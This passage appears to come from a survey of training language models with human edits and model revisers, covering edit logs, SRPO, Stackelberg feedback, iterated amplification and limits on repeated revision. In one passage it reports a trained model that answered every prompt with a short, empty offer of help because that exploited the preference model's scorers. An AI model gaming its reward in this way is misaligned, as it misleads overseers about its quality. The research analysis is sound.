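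The last method in the table trains all three models and chooses one for each new task. It subtracts a bonus from the average edit cost so far of models it has seldom tried, then picks the model with the lowest result. Across the columns, it fell short of the best method by at most 0.159, compared with 0.161 for the combined loss. The two are effectively tied, given standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.01 across runs.

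CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators mark passages they disliked in a model's responses and explain why. The model then rewrote the passages one at a time. Human judges preferred a model trained on these successive versions to one trained on the annotators' choices between whole responses. The difference in ratings implies that the first model would win about 73% of direct comparisons. Marking passages took the annotators only 9% longer than choosing between responses. However, the model made the edits itself, following the annotators' instructions.

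### When the edit contains something the model could not know

Misra and colleagues' simulated user knows the hidden preferences but otherwise works from the same document as the writer. Real users also know things that aren't in the document. The manager might add that the driver phoned this morning, and a model fine-tuned on her version would learn to mention phone calls that never happened.

*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined software-drafted notes from 30,000 medical consultations, which clinicians could edit. It estimates that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support, such as an observation the clinician had never said aloud.

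Because those records are private, the study tested the consequences on 5,821 public hospital records. GPT-5.5 simulated the edits, taking every added fact from a clinician's actual summary. Three small models fine-tuned on the edited texts wrote summaries closer to the clinicians' but invented more information. One model's factual accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

Jeong and colleagues then had a language model identify and undo the unsupported edits before training. This kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients, and in nine cases they judged the summary from the model trained with filtering at least as well supported by the records as the original model's. When the model was trained without filtering, they judged the original model's summary better supported in eight cases. The filter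 also makes mistakes, and in one check its judgments matched those of clinicians on only 78% of edits.

No amount of training on edits will eliminate the need to edit drafts like these. The model must either have access to the missing information or leave a gap for the clinician to fill.

### What it means when nobody edits

Fine-tuning uses an unchanged draft as a demonstration, and a cost model counts it as a draft that needed no work. The preference perceptron and DPO learn nothing from it, because they use the difference between two versions and here there is none. Gao and colleagues' system keeps the preference it used for the draft if the user changes little or nothing. If it prompted GPT-4 to explain an edit when there was none, GPT-4 would output that the user had no preference.

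Keeping the preference is reasonable with the simulated user, who checks every draft against the hidden preferences and edits any that falls short. But a real person may leave a draft alone because it is good, because checking it is too much work, or because the mistakes don't matter to her.

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked primary care physicians to review AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. According to the medical reference service Epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Another summary of the study, PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. Some physicians must therefore have edited a draft but left the error in.

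Suppose half of all drafts are flawless, and a user sends 90% of the flawless ones and 40% of the flawed ones unedited. Only 69% of her unedited drafts are flawless. If she sent only 5% of the flawed ones unedited, the figure would be 95%. How strongly a lack of edits suggests that a draft is flawless depends mostly on how often she misses a flaw, which the edit log doesn't record.

Some flaws are also easier to miss than others. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, points out that omissions are hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. But the review also reports that human editing reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

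People also reject drafts without improving them. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, followed 1,141 software developers through 53,600 edits of code they had accepted from an AI system. The developers mostly kept the code whole or deleted it, and they abandoned 31% of it within 15 minutes. Deleting code shows that the developer didn't want it, but gives the model no better version to learn from. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of them before sending. If a clinician ignores a draft and writes her own reply, a log of edits may not record it.

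Even in an edited draft, an untouched sentence isn't necessarily good. CH-Wang and colleagues found almost no agreement between annotators on which passages to mark. They don't take this as disagreement about quality, because nobody asked the annotators to mark every fault, and they might well have accepted each other's complaints.

The cautious response is to discard the unedited cases. Shivaswamy and Joachims suggest this for their web-search study, because a system can easily detect when a student's clicks left the ranking unchanged. That happened for about a quarter of queries. Discarding them would also lose the cases where the student needed only the first result.

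A better approach would be to find out whether the user read the draft. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and used their webcams to track where they looked. A model predicted the workers' preferences with 55% accuracy without this information and 64% with it. The same signals could help separate drafts people read from those they sent without reading, although few office workers would want their email program to track their eye movements.

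In a chat, a user who dislikes a response may say what is wrong with it in the next message instead of editing it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that training on the content of such messages improved answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

### What edit distance leaves out

Edit distance counts changed words, whatever they mean. If a manager's draft says a delivery will arrive on Friday and it won't, inserting "not" adds 1 to the distance. Swapping two 40-word paragraphs adds about 80, even if either order would have been fine. Training a model to reduce edit distance therefore rewards it far more for matching the paragraph order than for getting the delivery date right.

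According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians often correct names, doses and test details, where a tiny change can alter the meaning. They also turn long paragraphs into bullet lists and move a patient's history from one section to another.

Edit distance also doesn't measure the time people spend reading. If a physician checks a reply for ten minutes and finds nothing to change, the edit distance is zero. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care staff, described in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add to clinicians' work. Dividing the distance by the length of the draft, as Misra and colleagues do, also favors padding. If a draft is padded from 100 words to 200, and the user leaves the padding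 in and makes the same 20 changes, the result halves.

The best evidence on how edit distance relates to quality comes from *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), in which 18 professional writers edited 1,057 paragraphs written by language models and rated each one before and after editing. Writers tended to change more in paragraphs whose original versions they rated lower, but the correlation was only −0.31, so edit distance accounted for about a tenth of the variation in ratings. The same people did the editing and the rating, which probably made the correlation stronger than it would be with independent judges.

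The number of edits depends partly on the editor. When three of the writers worked on the same 50 paragraphs, one made an average of 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. Even paragraphs rated 10 out of 10, after adjusting for how generously each writer scored, received an average of 2.4 edits.

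## How is a model trained to write what its reviser cannot improve?

The simplest way to use a reviser in training is to let it improve the model's drafts, then fine-tune the model on the improved texts. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used this method at Anthropic to make an assistant less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers.

They took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The model answered, criticised its answer according to one of 16 written principles picked at random, and rewrote the answer to address the criticism. It did this four times per prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned a language model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful. (A round of reinforcement learning followed.)

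The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. A scoring model trained on human judgments gave each further revision a higher score for harmlessness, but another scoring model gave the revisions lower and lower scores for helpfulness. Large models revised about as well without critiques, many of which were inaccurate or overstated.

This recipe trains the model to imitate the reviser's text without checking whether the reviser would change it again. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned on the revisions from all four rounds, so the training data included texts that the model later rewrote. If the manager would change email A to B, and B to C, fine-tuning on her first revision teaches the model to write B, which she would still change.

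The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes many newer methods that train on the draft and the revision together. For example, in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo make small improvements to answers from the weaker Llama 3 8B, then trained Llama to prefer the revisions to its own drafts. This training closed 45% of the gap between the two models on a general benchmark. It also worked better than pairing Llama's drafts with answers GPT-4 Turbo had written from scratch, probably because a small revision makes it clearer what was wrong with the draft.

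Training a model on the comparison between draft and rewrite can matter a lot. When CH-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the final rewrites alone, human judges rated it no better than the original. When they then trained it to prefer each final rewrite to the first draft, its rating implied it would beat the original in about 79% of comparisons. The margin of error is wide because the judges made only 263 comparisons across seven models.

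A draft paired with its revision shows only that the revision is better. Training a model to write what its reviser can't improve requires an objective that includes what the reviser would do with the model's own output.

### A game between a writer and a reviser

Choi and colleagues set this up as a game and call their method Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization (SRPO). A writer π produces a draft y. A reviser q sees the draft and produces y′. The reviser tries to make people prefer y′ to y, and the writer tries to prevent this by producing drafts that are hard to improve:

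min over π, max over q: E[p(y′ ≻ y | x)] − β · KL(q ‖ q_ref) + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E is the average over the writer's drafts and the reviser's revisions, and β is the weight of each player's KL penalty.

We can solve the game by starting with the reviser. For any given draft, the reviser faces the usual RLHF problem, with the share of people who prefer the revision as the reward. The solution therefore has the usual form:

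q*(y′ | x, y) = q_ref(y′ | x, y) · exp(p(y′ ≻ y | x) / β) / Z*(x, y).

Z*(x, y) is the sum of the numerator over all possible revisions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. It also measures how improvable the draft is, because it is large when the reference reviser has a reasonable chance of producing something that people clearly prefer. Against the best reviser, a draft costs the writer exactly β · log Z*(x, y). Adding the writer's own penalty gives the best writer:

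π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) / Z*(x, y).

Suppose there are only two possible emails, one polite and one curt, and 80% of people prefer the polite one. Both reference policies pick each email half the time, and β is 0.1. Z* is about 78 for the polite email and 1,565 for the curt one, so the writer produces the polite email about 20 times as often as the curt one, or 95% of the time.

The formula is closely related to the definition of a good output as one the reviser leaves unchanged. A draft ties with itself, so p(y ≻ y | x) is ½, and the best reviser returns it unchanged with probability q_ref(y | x, y) · exp(1 / (2β)) / Z*(x, y), which is also inversely proportional to Z*. If the reference reviser is equally likely to leave any draft unchanged, the best writer multiplies each draft's probability under the reference policy by the chance that the best reviser leaves it unchanged, then rescales.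 In the example, the reviser returns the polite email unchanged 95% of the time and the curt one 5% of the time.

Z* depends on both what people prefer and which improvements the reference reviser is likely to find. If the reference reviser returned the curt email unchanged 99% of the time, Z* for that email would fall to about 177. The writer would then produce it 31% of the time, even though people would like it no more than before.

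### Turning the game into a supervised loss

Z* is a sum over every possible revision, which nobody can compute for a language model. Choi and colleagues remove it in much the same way as DPO removes its reward model. Z* appears in the formulas for both the best reviser and the best writer, so they can combine the two formulas and eliminate it. Write

R(y → y′) = log(q(y′ | x, y) / q_ref(y′ | x, y)) and W(y) = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

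R measures how much more likely the trained reviser is than the reference reviser to change y into y′, and W makes the same comparison for writing y in the first place. At the solution of the game,

p(y′ ≻ y | x) = ½ + (β / 2) · [R(y → y′) − R(y′ → y) + W(y′) − W(y)].

In the two-email example, y is the curt email and y′ is the polite one. The R terms differ by 3 and so do the W terms, so the formula gives 0.5 + 0.05 × 6 = 0.8, the share of people who prefer the polite email.

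Developers can fit this equation to ordinary comparison data. If a person preferred y_w to y_l, they set the preference to 1 and minimise

(β · [R(y_l → y_w) − R(y_w → y_l) + W(y_w) − W(y_l)] − 1)².

This makes the writer more likely to produce the preferred response and the reviser more likely to change the rejected response into it. (Two intermediate equations in the paper swap y and y′ in the W terms, but the final loss has them the right way round.)

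A further loss trains only the reviser. The reviser learns to replace the draft with the preferred response if the draft is the rejected one, and to return it unchanged if it is already the preferred one.

The same language model writes the draft and revises it, with the draft added to its prompt for the revision. Training needs no reward model and no new responses. The derivation doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, as DPO's does, so it also covers cyclic preferences. In theory, the solution doesn't depend on the sampling policy, which matters when conditions change.

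Choi and colleagues train the reviser by comparing different revisions of the same draft. They point out that a reviser fine-tuned on drafts paired with corrected versions might learn to ignore the draft and write the correct answer from the prompt alone, which the comparison is meant to prevent.

### How well SRPO works

Choi and colleagues first tested SRPO on summarising Reddit posts. They trained LLaMA-7B on 93,000 human comparisons of summaries, then had GPT-4 compare the model's summaries with ones people had written. The SRPO model's summaries improved with revision and were best after four rounds. Models trained with DPO, or with a related method called IPO, did not improve their summaries when asked to revise them. On posts like those in the training data, SRPO's lead over both methods was fairly small.

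The harder test used Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding prompts. Choi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and compared its answers with those of Meta's instruction-tuned version, this time with GPT-4o as the judge. After one revision, the SRPO model won 56% of comparisons. Further revisions lowered its win rate, so the reviser was changing answers it should have left alone.

Most of SRPO's advantage over DPO and IPO appears only after revision. In direct comparisons between the trained models, SRPO's first drafts beat DPO's 54% of the time and IPO's 51% of the time. After each model had revised its own answer once, SRPO won 67.5% of comparisons with DPO and 57.5% with IPO.

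Another experiment with the summaries supports the same conclusion. Training with only the reviser's loss nearly matched the best results, while training with only the joint loss for writer and reviser did not. The model seems to have benefited more from learning to revise than from learning to write drafts the reviser cannot improve.

### Training a Leader and a Follower

Pásztor and colleagues call their version Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback, after the economist who studied games in which one player moves first. The Leader writes, the Follower revises, and the objective is

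max over π, min over q: E[p(y ≻ y′ | x)] + τ_F · KL(q ‖ q_ref) − τ_L · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here the Leader maximises the chance that people prefer its draft to the revision, or equivalently minimises the chance that they prefer the revision. If both penalty weights equal β, this game is the same as SRPO's.

The Leader's penalty weight, τ_L, can also differ from the Follower's, τ_F. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) prove in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that, for a broader class of games, the best Leader is proportional to π_ref · Z*^(−τ_F / τ_L). (The formula in the appendix by Pásztor and colleagues leaves out the Follower's penalty.) In the two-email example, raising the Leader's weight to 0.2 while keeping the Follower's at 0.1 would reduce how often the Leader writes the polite email from 95% to 82%.

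SRPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas Pásztor and colleagues have the model play the game during training. In each round, the Leader answers a prompt, the Follower sees that answer and tries to beat it, and a preference model estimates which of the two answers people would prefer. The algorithm makes the Leader's answer more likely if it did well against the Follower's, and the Follower's answer more likely if it won.

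The Follower learns faster than the Leader. If the Follower learned too slowly, the Leader could do well by writing answers with flaws that the Follower had not yet learned to fix. A fast Follower's revisions stay close to the best available, so they show more accurately how the Leader's answers could be improved.

One language model plays both roles to save memory. As Follower, it sees the prompt, the Leader's answer and the instruction "Improve the previous answer!" The two roles share weights and so can't have separate learning rates. Instead, the researchers multiply the Follower's part of the loss by a constant, 5 in the main experiments. Raising it to 10 made the model worse in both roles.

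The theory guarantees only that the average of the policies over training approaches the solution, and only when the algorithm can adjust each response's probability separately. Formenti and colleagues describe a related algorithm whose latest policies converge, with an error bound that shrinks by a constant factor each step. This algorithm also has to adjust each probability separately, which language models don't allow. When they adapted it to language models, training was often unstable until they increased the Follower's relative learning speed gradually.

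### What the Follower can improve

Pásztor and colleagues started with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and trained one copy with their method, one with RLHF and one to approximate the Nash solution. They then had each model revise the others' drafts. The table shows how often the preference model chose the revision over the draft.

| Reviser | Original model's drafts | RLHF model's drafts | Nash model's drafts | Leader's drafts |
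|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55% | 44% | 36% | 36% |
| RLHF model | 53% | 40% | 37% | 36% |
| Nash model | 71% | 60% | 49% | 48% |
| Follower | 80% | 67% | 60% | 61% |

The Follower improved every model's drafts, although it had trained only on drafts from its Leader. Its revisions beat the Leader's drafts in 60.5% of comparisons in the main tournament. Like the untrained revisers in the studies mentioned earlier, the original model and the RLHF model made most of the better drafts worse.

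It is less clear that the Follower uses the draft. Its revisions beat the original model's answers 80.3% of the time when it revised those answers, and 80.0% of the time when it revised its own Leader's answers instead. The same comparison for the RLHF model's answers, and for the Nash model's, also gives two figures within one percentage point of each other. The Follower seems to produce answers of about the same quality whichever draft it receives, so it may have learned mainly to write a better answer on the second attempt.

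The researchers also applied the method to an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 project and tested it on two public benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and the score corrects for answer length. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
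| Starting model | 8.8% | 67.5% |
| Starting model trained with DPO | 33.4% | 75.2% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 61.9% |

Revision raised the AlpacaEval score by almost ten points but lowered IFEval accuracy by about as much. The manager might get a more attractive email that exceeds her 100-word limit. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt may be the cause, because even before this training, the starting model followed instructions less reliably when it acted as the Follower.

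### Why the first drafts can still be improved

In both methods, the reviser can still improve the writer's first drafts after training, so neither reaches the fixed point its objective describes. SRPO's Reddit summaries kept improving for four rounds of revision. In the Stackelberg experiments, the Follower's win rate against its own Leader rose from 60.5% to about 69% with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

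This doesn't necessarily mean training failed. In the three-response cycle described earlier, the Follower wins 60% of the time even if both players play perfectly. The KL penalty also leaves some drafts that the reviser can improve. In the two-email example, the best writer still produces the curt email 5% of the time, and the reviser nearly always replaces it.

Still, the larger Leaders may not have finished learning. The 3-billion-parameter Leader was still improving when training stopped, and the Nash model's first answers beat the Leader's 64% of the time. Comparing the Follower's win rate on prompts with and without preference cycles would help show how much of its advantage comes from those cycles and how much from the Leader's incomplete training.

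A Follower can add little even when the Leader's answers are poor. In one run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers gave both players' losses equal weight. The Leader's answers beat the original model's 85.0% of the time and the Follower's did so 85.1% of the time, so revision added almost nothing. But the model had learned to respond to every prompt with a short, empty offer to help if the user gave more detail. Two of the five scorers in the preference model rewarded short and simple answers, so these replies scored well on both.

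Letting models judge the results is risky, and both papers used models for all the preference judgments in their evaluations. In the Qwen experiments, the same preference model trained the players and determined which of them won, so an answer that exploited the model's flaws would score well in both training and testing.

Formenti and colleagues use the game to look for such flaws. They train five preference models on separate data, then reward the Follower for finding responses on which the five disagree, while the Leader tries to write answers that leave little room for disagreement. Disagreement helped predict the preference models' errors, measured against the verdicts of another language model that stood in for human judgment. The five models' average verdict was wrong on 41% of the tenth of comparisons where they disagreed most, compared with 24% overall.

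Their Leader also did about as well as one trained with the method of Pásztor and colleagues, winning 50.7% of comparisons. It did so even though its training never directly rewarded answers people would prefer. The experiments used small models, so the result may not hold at larger scales.

### Rewarding correct answers instead

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so no preference model is needed. *ThinkTwice* (Jiao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to solve problems and revise its own solutions. The model first makes several attempts at each problem and receives a reward for each correct answer. The algorithm then picks one of these attempts at random and prompts the model to review and improve it, without revealing whether it was correct. The model receives the same reward if the revised answer is correct.

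The reviser learns when to leave an answer alone, because it loses the reward if it changes a correct answer to an incorrect one. Early in training, the model mostly learned from fixing mistakes. In the second half of training, the share of correct answers it changed to incorrect ones fell almost to zero. A model trained only to solve problems made this error at more than five times the rate of the best ThinkTwice model. The trained reviser still rewrote the text of correct solutions, often shortening it, while keeping the final answer.

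First attempts could still be improved here too. With the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, the chance that at least one of four attempts was correct averaged 65.6% across five benchmarks before revision and 71.9% after it. Some of that gain may come from having a second try, since the model trained only to solve problems also improved, from 62.2% to 67.4%.

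## Where does a stronger reviser come from, and when does its help run out?

To improve a draft, a reviser has to know or notice something that the writer missed. Developers can use experts or a larger model as revisers until the writer is the best model available and its drafts are too hard for people to check. They then usually give the model help, such as more time, a search program or copies of itself, and have it revise drafts it wrote without that help. Developers train the model to produce the revised versions by itself, and repeat the process.

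### Improving one decision at a time

The clearest case where this works is policy iteration, a method for tasks that consist of a series of decisions. A policy specifies what to do in every possible situation. For each situation, the improvement step compares the available choices, assuming that all later decisions follow the old policy. Wherever another choice leads to a better result, the new policy specifies that choice instead.

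If this step changes nothing, the policy is optimal. For a task with a fixed number of decisions, we can prove this by working backwards. The last decision must be the best one in every situation, or the step would have changed it. The second-to-last decision is therefore followed by the best possible last decision, so if no other choice improves the result, it is optimal too. The same argument applies to each earlier decision, back to the first.

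The reviser in the earlier example got stuck on a formal email because the half-friendly version was worse. An improvement step applied to the writer's policy can avoid this. Suppose the writer chooses an opening and then a body, and the initial policy is to make both formal. In the first round, the email stays the same, but the step also considers what should follow a friendly opening, even though the policy never writes one, and changes the body in that case to a friendly one. In the second round, a friendly opening leads to the fully friendly email, which is the best one, so the step changes the opening too. A reviser who looked only at the finished emails would have stopped after the first round.

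The guarantee holds only if the step compares every choice in every situation, including situations that never arise, using exact information about what each choice leads to. The description of a situation must include everything that affects what happens next, and the goal must stay the same. If the estimated value of each choice can be wrong by up to ε, the step may leave in place a choice that is 2ε worse than the best one, and over T decisions the policy may fall 2εT short. With 20 decisions and errors of up to 0.01, the shortfall could be 0.4.

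AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, uses an approximate version of this method. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, along with an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search program explores hundreds of continuations. It starts with the moves the network rates highly and spends more of the search on those that turn out well. The share of the search spent on each move becomes its revised probability. Training then shifts the network's move probabilities towards the revised ones, and its estimates towards the actual results of the games. A better network also improves the next search.

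In AlphaZero, the search is the reviser, although it relies on the network it revises. It can do so safely because the rules determine exactly where each move leads and who wins. If the search leaves a move unchanged, that shows only that this amount of search can't improve it. In DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, the trained network still played far worse without search than with it.

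### A person who consults copies of himself

Most questions don't come with rules that determine the right answer. Iterated amplification, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, replaces the search program with a person. She splits a question into smaller ones, gives them to copies of the current model, and combines their answers. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly, and she uses the new model to tackle harder questions.

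If this process ever settles, the final model answers as the person would with help from that same model. Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016) defines this end point directly. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. This process is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

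Let F be the operation that takes any machine M and returns a machine that answers as Hugh would with access to M. HCH is then a fixed point of F:

F(HCH) = HCH.

The fixed point is HCH as a whole, not any single answer it gives. If Hugh can consult HCH, he will answer a question the same way HCH does. But he might change that answer if someone showed it to him and asked him to improve it, because that is a different question from the original.

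Readers of the essay asked how the chain of copies ends. If Hugh passes every question on and repeats the reply, nobody does any work, and any machine satisfies the definition. So Hugh has to answer easy questions himself and split hard ones into smaller questions to pass on. For example, he may be unable to prove a theorem but see that it follows from three simpler results. He asks for a proof of each, and each copy either proves its result or splits it again. If every chain ends, the answers at the bottom determine all the others, and there is only one HCH. Otherwise there can be several, and Christiano accepts that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

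He offers HCH as the best way he knows to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", while admitting that it has plenty of problems. The hope is that the answer reflects far more thought than one person could manage, although every step in it is a judgment Hugh would make. (Philosophers have used idealised advisers for a similar purpose.)

Nobody can build HCH itself, but Christiano describes versions that a learning algorithm could approximate. In one, the algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting that algorithm. In another, it produces the output a person will rate most highly after consulting the algorithm. The second is closer to judging a draft with a reviser, because the person uses the algorithm's help to assess something already written. Neither version can be more capable than the algorithm it uses. Christiano guesses that the second could match the algorithm's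 abilities and that the first probably couldn't. He also expects a cautious person to get less done but be more likely to end up with answers that reflect their own interests.

### Whether splitting a question preserves ability

The main dispute is whether many people who each see a small part of a problem can do what one person could do with years of study. A reader asked what Hugh could achieve with ten levels of copies, if each copy had one day and could ask ten questions. Together, the copies would work for about 1.1 billion days, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, if the copies could pass on references to information without reading all of it. He added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that a day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

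Sceptics doubt that people can hand over everything they understand. Someone who has worked with a theory for years has a sense of which approaches are promising, but may be unable to write it down. A newcomer with a week could spend all of it reading what others had found, with no time to add to it. A translator may get a feel for a phrase only by reading the whole passage, which she couldn't do if each person saw only a few words.

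Defenders reply that people can divide up anything they can state formally, with each person keeping track of one condition. This would be very slow, but the tree only has to supply training examples, and the trained model can be fast. Instead of relying on a flash of insight, people in the tree could try an enormous number of ideas and check each one. A model could also learn from data the skills that people pick up from experience.

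The last reply is a concession that some of the help has to come from data and not from splitting questions. The reply about insight depends on how reliable the checking is, because a large enough search may turn up a wrong idea that convinces everyone who checks a part of it. If nobody in the tree can detect the mistake, HCH will leave it in.

### The ceiling on repeated revision

When a reviser makes mistakes, we can calculate how far repeated revision will get. Suppose that in each round it repairs a share b of the wrong answers and spoils a share a of the right ones. If x is the share of right answers before a round, the share afterwards is

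x′ = (1 − a) · x + b · (1 − x).

Accuracy settles at b / (a + b) wherever it starts, as in the earlier example of a model rewriting its solutions to math problems. Each round multiplies the difference between the current accuracy and this value by 1 − a − b.

If a reviser repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones in each round, accuracy approaches 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%. Accuracy that starts at 50% rises to 63% after one round and 82% after five. If it starts at 90%, it falls to 88.5% after one round and continues down towards 86%.

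Revision helps only if b / a is greater than x / (1 − x). The repair rate must be more than nine times the spoiling rate for a writer with 90% accuracy, and more than 99 times for one with 99% accuracy. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect and notes that it matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, turn the formula into a rule for when to revise. They train small networks to predict the starting accuracy and the two rates for each question, and skip revision if the predicted accuracy is above the ceiling, with a margin for error. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses the same two rates to audit self-revision and other steps in multi-step AI systems.

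The ceiling depends on the prompt as well as the model. Yang and colleagues describe a test in which Llama 3 8B abandoned many correct answers to school math problems when asked "Are you sure?" The ceiling fell below the model's starting accuracy, so revision made the answers worse. The researchers suggest trying several prompts and keeping the one with the highest ceiling.

They also found that the two rates stayed nearly constant from round to round for this model. The rates may still change as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but harder-to-fix mistakes. In its tests, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. After three rounds, GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors and DeepSeek no more than about 20%. These are old models, and the explanation is a hypothesis. If it is right, the repair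 rate falls as the writer improves, even though revision needs a higher repair rate when the writer is better.

### Counting repairs and spoiled answers

Two experiments show how much the balance can vary. *SIRIS* (2026) tested whether models could tell when a simulator's errors undermined a recommendation based on it, then had each model review its choice. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), Agarwal, Lin and colleagues trained one copy of a small coding model to write programs and another to audit them by writing a test that would expose a bug. In a side experiment, the writer revised its program after receiving the auditor's feedback. The researchers compared a pair of models trained with fixed rewards to a pair whose rewards changed during training.

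| Reviser | Repaired | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31 | 10 | +21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 15 | +2 |
| Coding model, fixed rewards | 15 | 4 | +11 |
| Coding model, changing rewards | 10 | 13 | −3 |

The coding model trained with changing rewards wrote better first drafts than the other model, but revision made its results slightly worse. This could happen even if both models repaired wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates, because it started with more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The counts are also small, and each model comes from a single training run.

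An older study found a similar pattern in ordinary written answers. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolution Fine-Tuning for Policy Optimization*, trained a reviser to turn poorer answers into better ones and scored each answer before and after revision with a reward model. The line that best fitted the results was

revised score = 0.32 × initial score + 2.37.

The two scores are equal at 2.37 / 0.68, or about 3.5. Answers that started below this usually improved, and answers that started above it got worse on average. An answer with a score of 0 would rise to about 2.4, while one with a score of 6 would fall to about 4.3.

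Some of this may be an illusion, because noise in the scores also flattens such a line. Suppose a reviser rewrites every answer without making any better or worse. If the scores had no noise, the slope would be 1. If half of the variation in the initial scores is noise, the slope will be about 0.5, and answers that scored high partly by luck will seem to get worse.

Another of their results is less open to this objection. GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt, and four separate reward models then judged the revisions. Of the answers the reviser changed, it improved 89% of those ranked last but only 33% of those ranked first. Luck in the reward models' scores can't explain this gap, because the rankings came from GPT-4.

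Chen and colleagues then taught the reviser when not to revise. They had it revise a new set of answers, measured how much each one improved, and trained it to label an answer as needing a major revision, a minor one or none. Among the top-ranked answers it changed, the share that improved rose to 56%. But the label "no revision" means the reviser would struggle to improve the answer, possibly because the answer is bad in a way it can't fix. The trained reviser left some poor answers unchanged.

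The reviser's help also ran out after one pass, since it had learned to write the best answer it could in a single attempt. Much of its help came from its size, 32 billion parameters compared with the main writer's 7 billion. Training the writer on revisions of its own answers raised its score on a ten-point benchmark from 6.33 to 6.89. Training it on the larger model's unrevised answers raised the score to 7.06, and using revised answers from both sources raised it to 7.32.

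### Checking as the source of the help

A simple model shows where a reviser's advantage comes from when it is no better at writing than the writer. Suppose it flags a wrong answer with probability d and a right answer with probability f. It replaces each flagged answer with a fresh attempt, which is right with probability g, the same as the writer's. The repair rate is then b = d · g and the spoiling rate is a = f · (1 − g). At the ceiling,

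x / (1 − x) = (d / f) · g / (1 − g).

So repeated revision multiplies the writer's odds of being right by d / f, which measures how well the reviser tells wrong answers from right ones. If the writer is right 60% of the time and the reviser flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the odds rise from 1.5 to 12, and accuracy reaches 92%. If the reviser flags right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy stays at 60% no matter how many rounds of revision there are.

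Training the writer on the revised answers could bring its first drafts up to 92%. With the same d / f, another cycle would then reach 99%. But d / f is likely to fall, because most of the remaining errors are ones the reviser failed to flag. Revision stops helping when the reviser can no longer tell the remaining errors from right answers.

Researchers call the difference between a model's ability to check answers and its ability to produce them the generation-verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre distinguish three kinds in *The Future of Facts* (2026). A computational gap exists because checking a solution, such as a completed puzzle, often takes far less work than finding one. A factual gap is like recognising a name you couldn't have recalled. People who can recognise great prose but couldn't write it have an aesthetic gap.

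To study the factual kind, they trained eight models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to tell whether a stated answer was correct before they could supply it. With more training, the models usually became good at both, which closed the gap. Training the models on unrelated facts then reopened it, because their ability to produce the answers declined much faster than their ability to check them.

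GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with real facts. For widely reported facts, such as the closing values of a stock index, the models became good at both tasks for recent years. For winning lottery numbers, which few people write about, the gap between the two tasks never fully closed. A model can therefore help itself with facts it has partly learned, but not with facts it has never encountered or has already learned well.

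The models were also poor at checking facts that had changed. After the researchers trained them on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. If the manager's delivery moved from Friday to Monday, a reviser like this might write "Monday" in its own email and still leave "Friday" in someone else's.

The gap doesn't always exist. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* cites evidence that it depends on the difficulty of the problem, the model that writes, and the model that checks.

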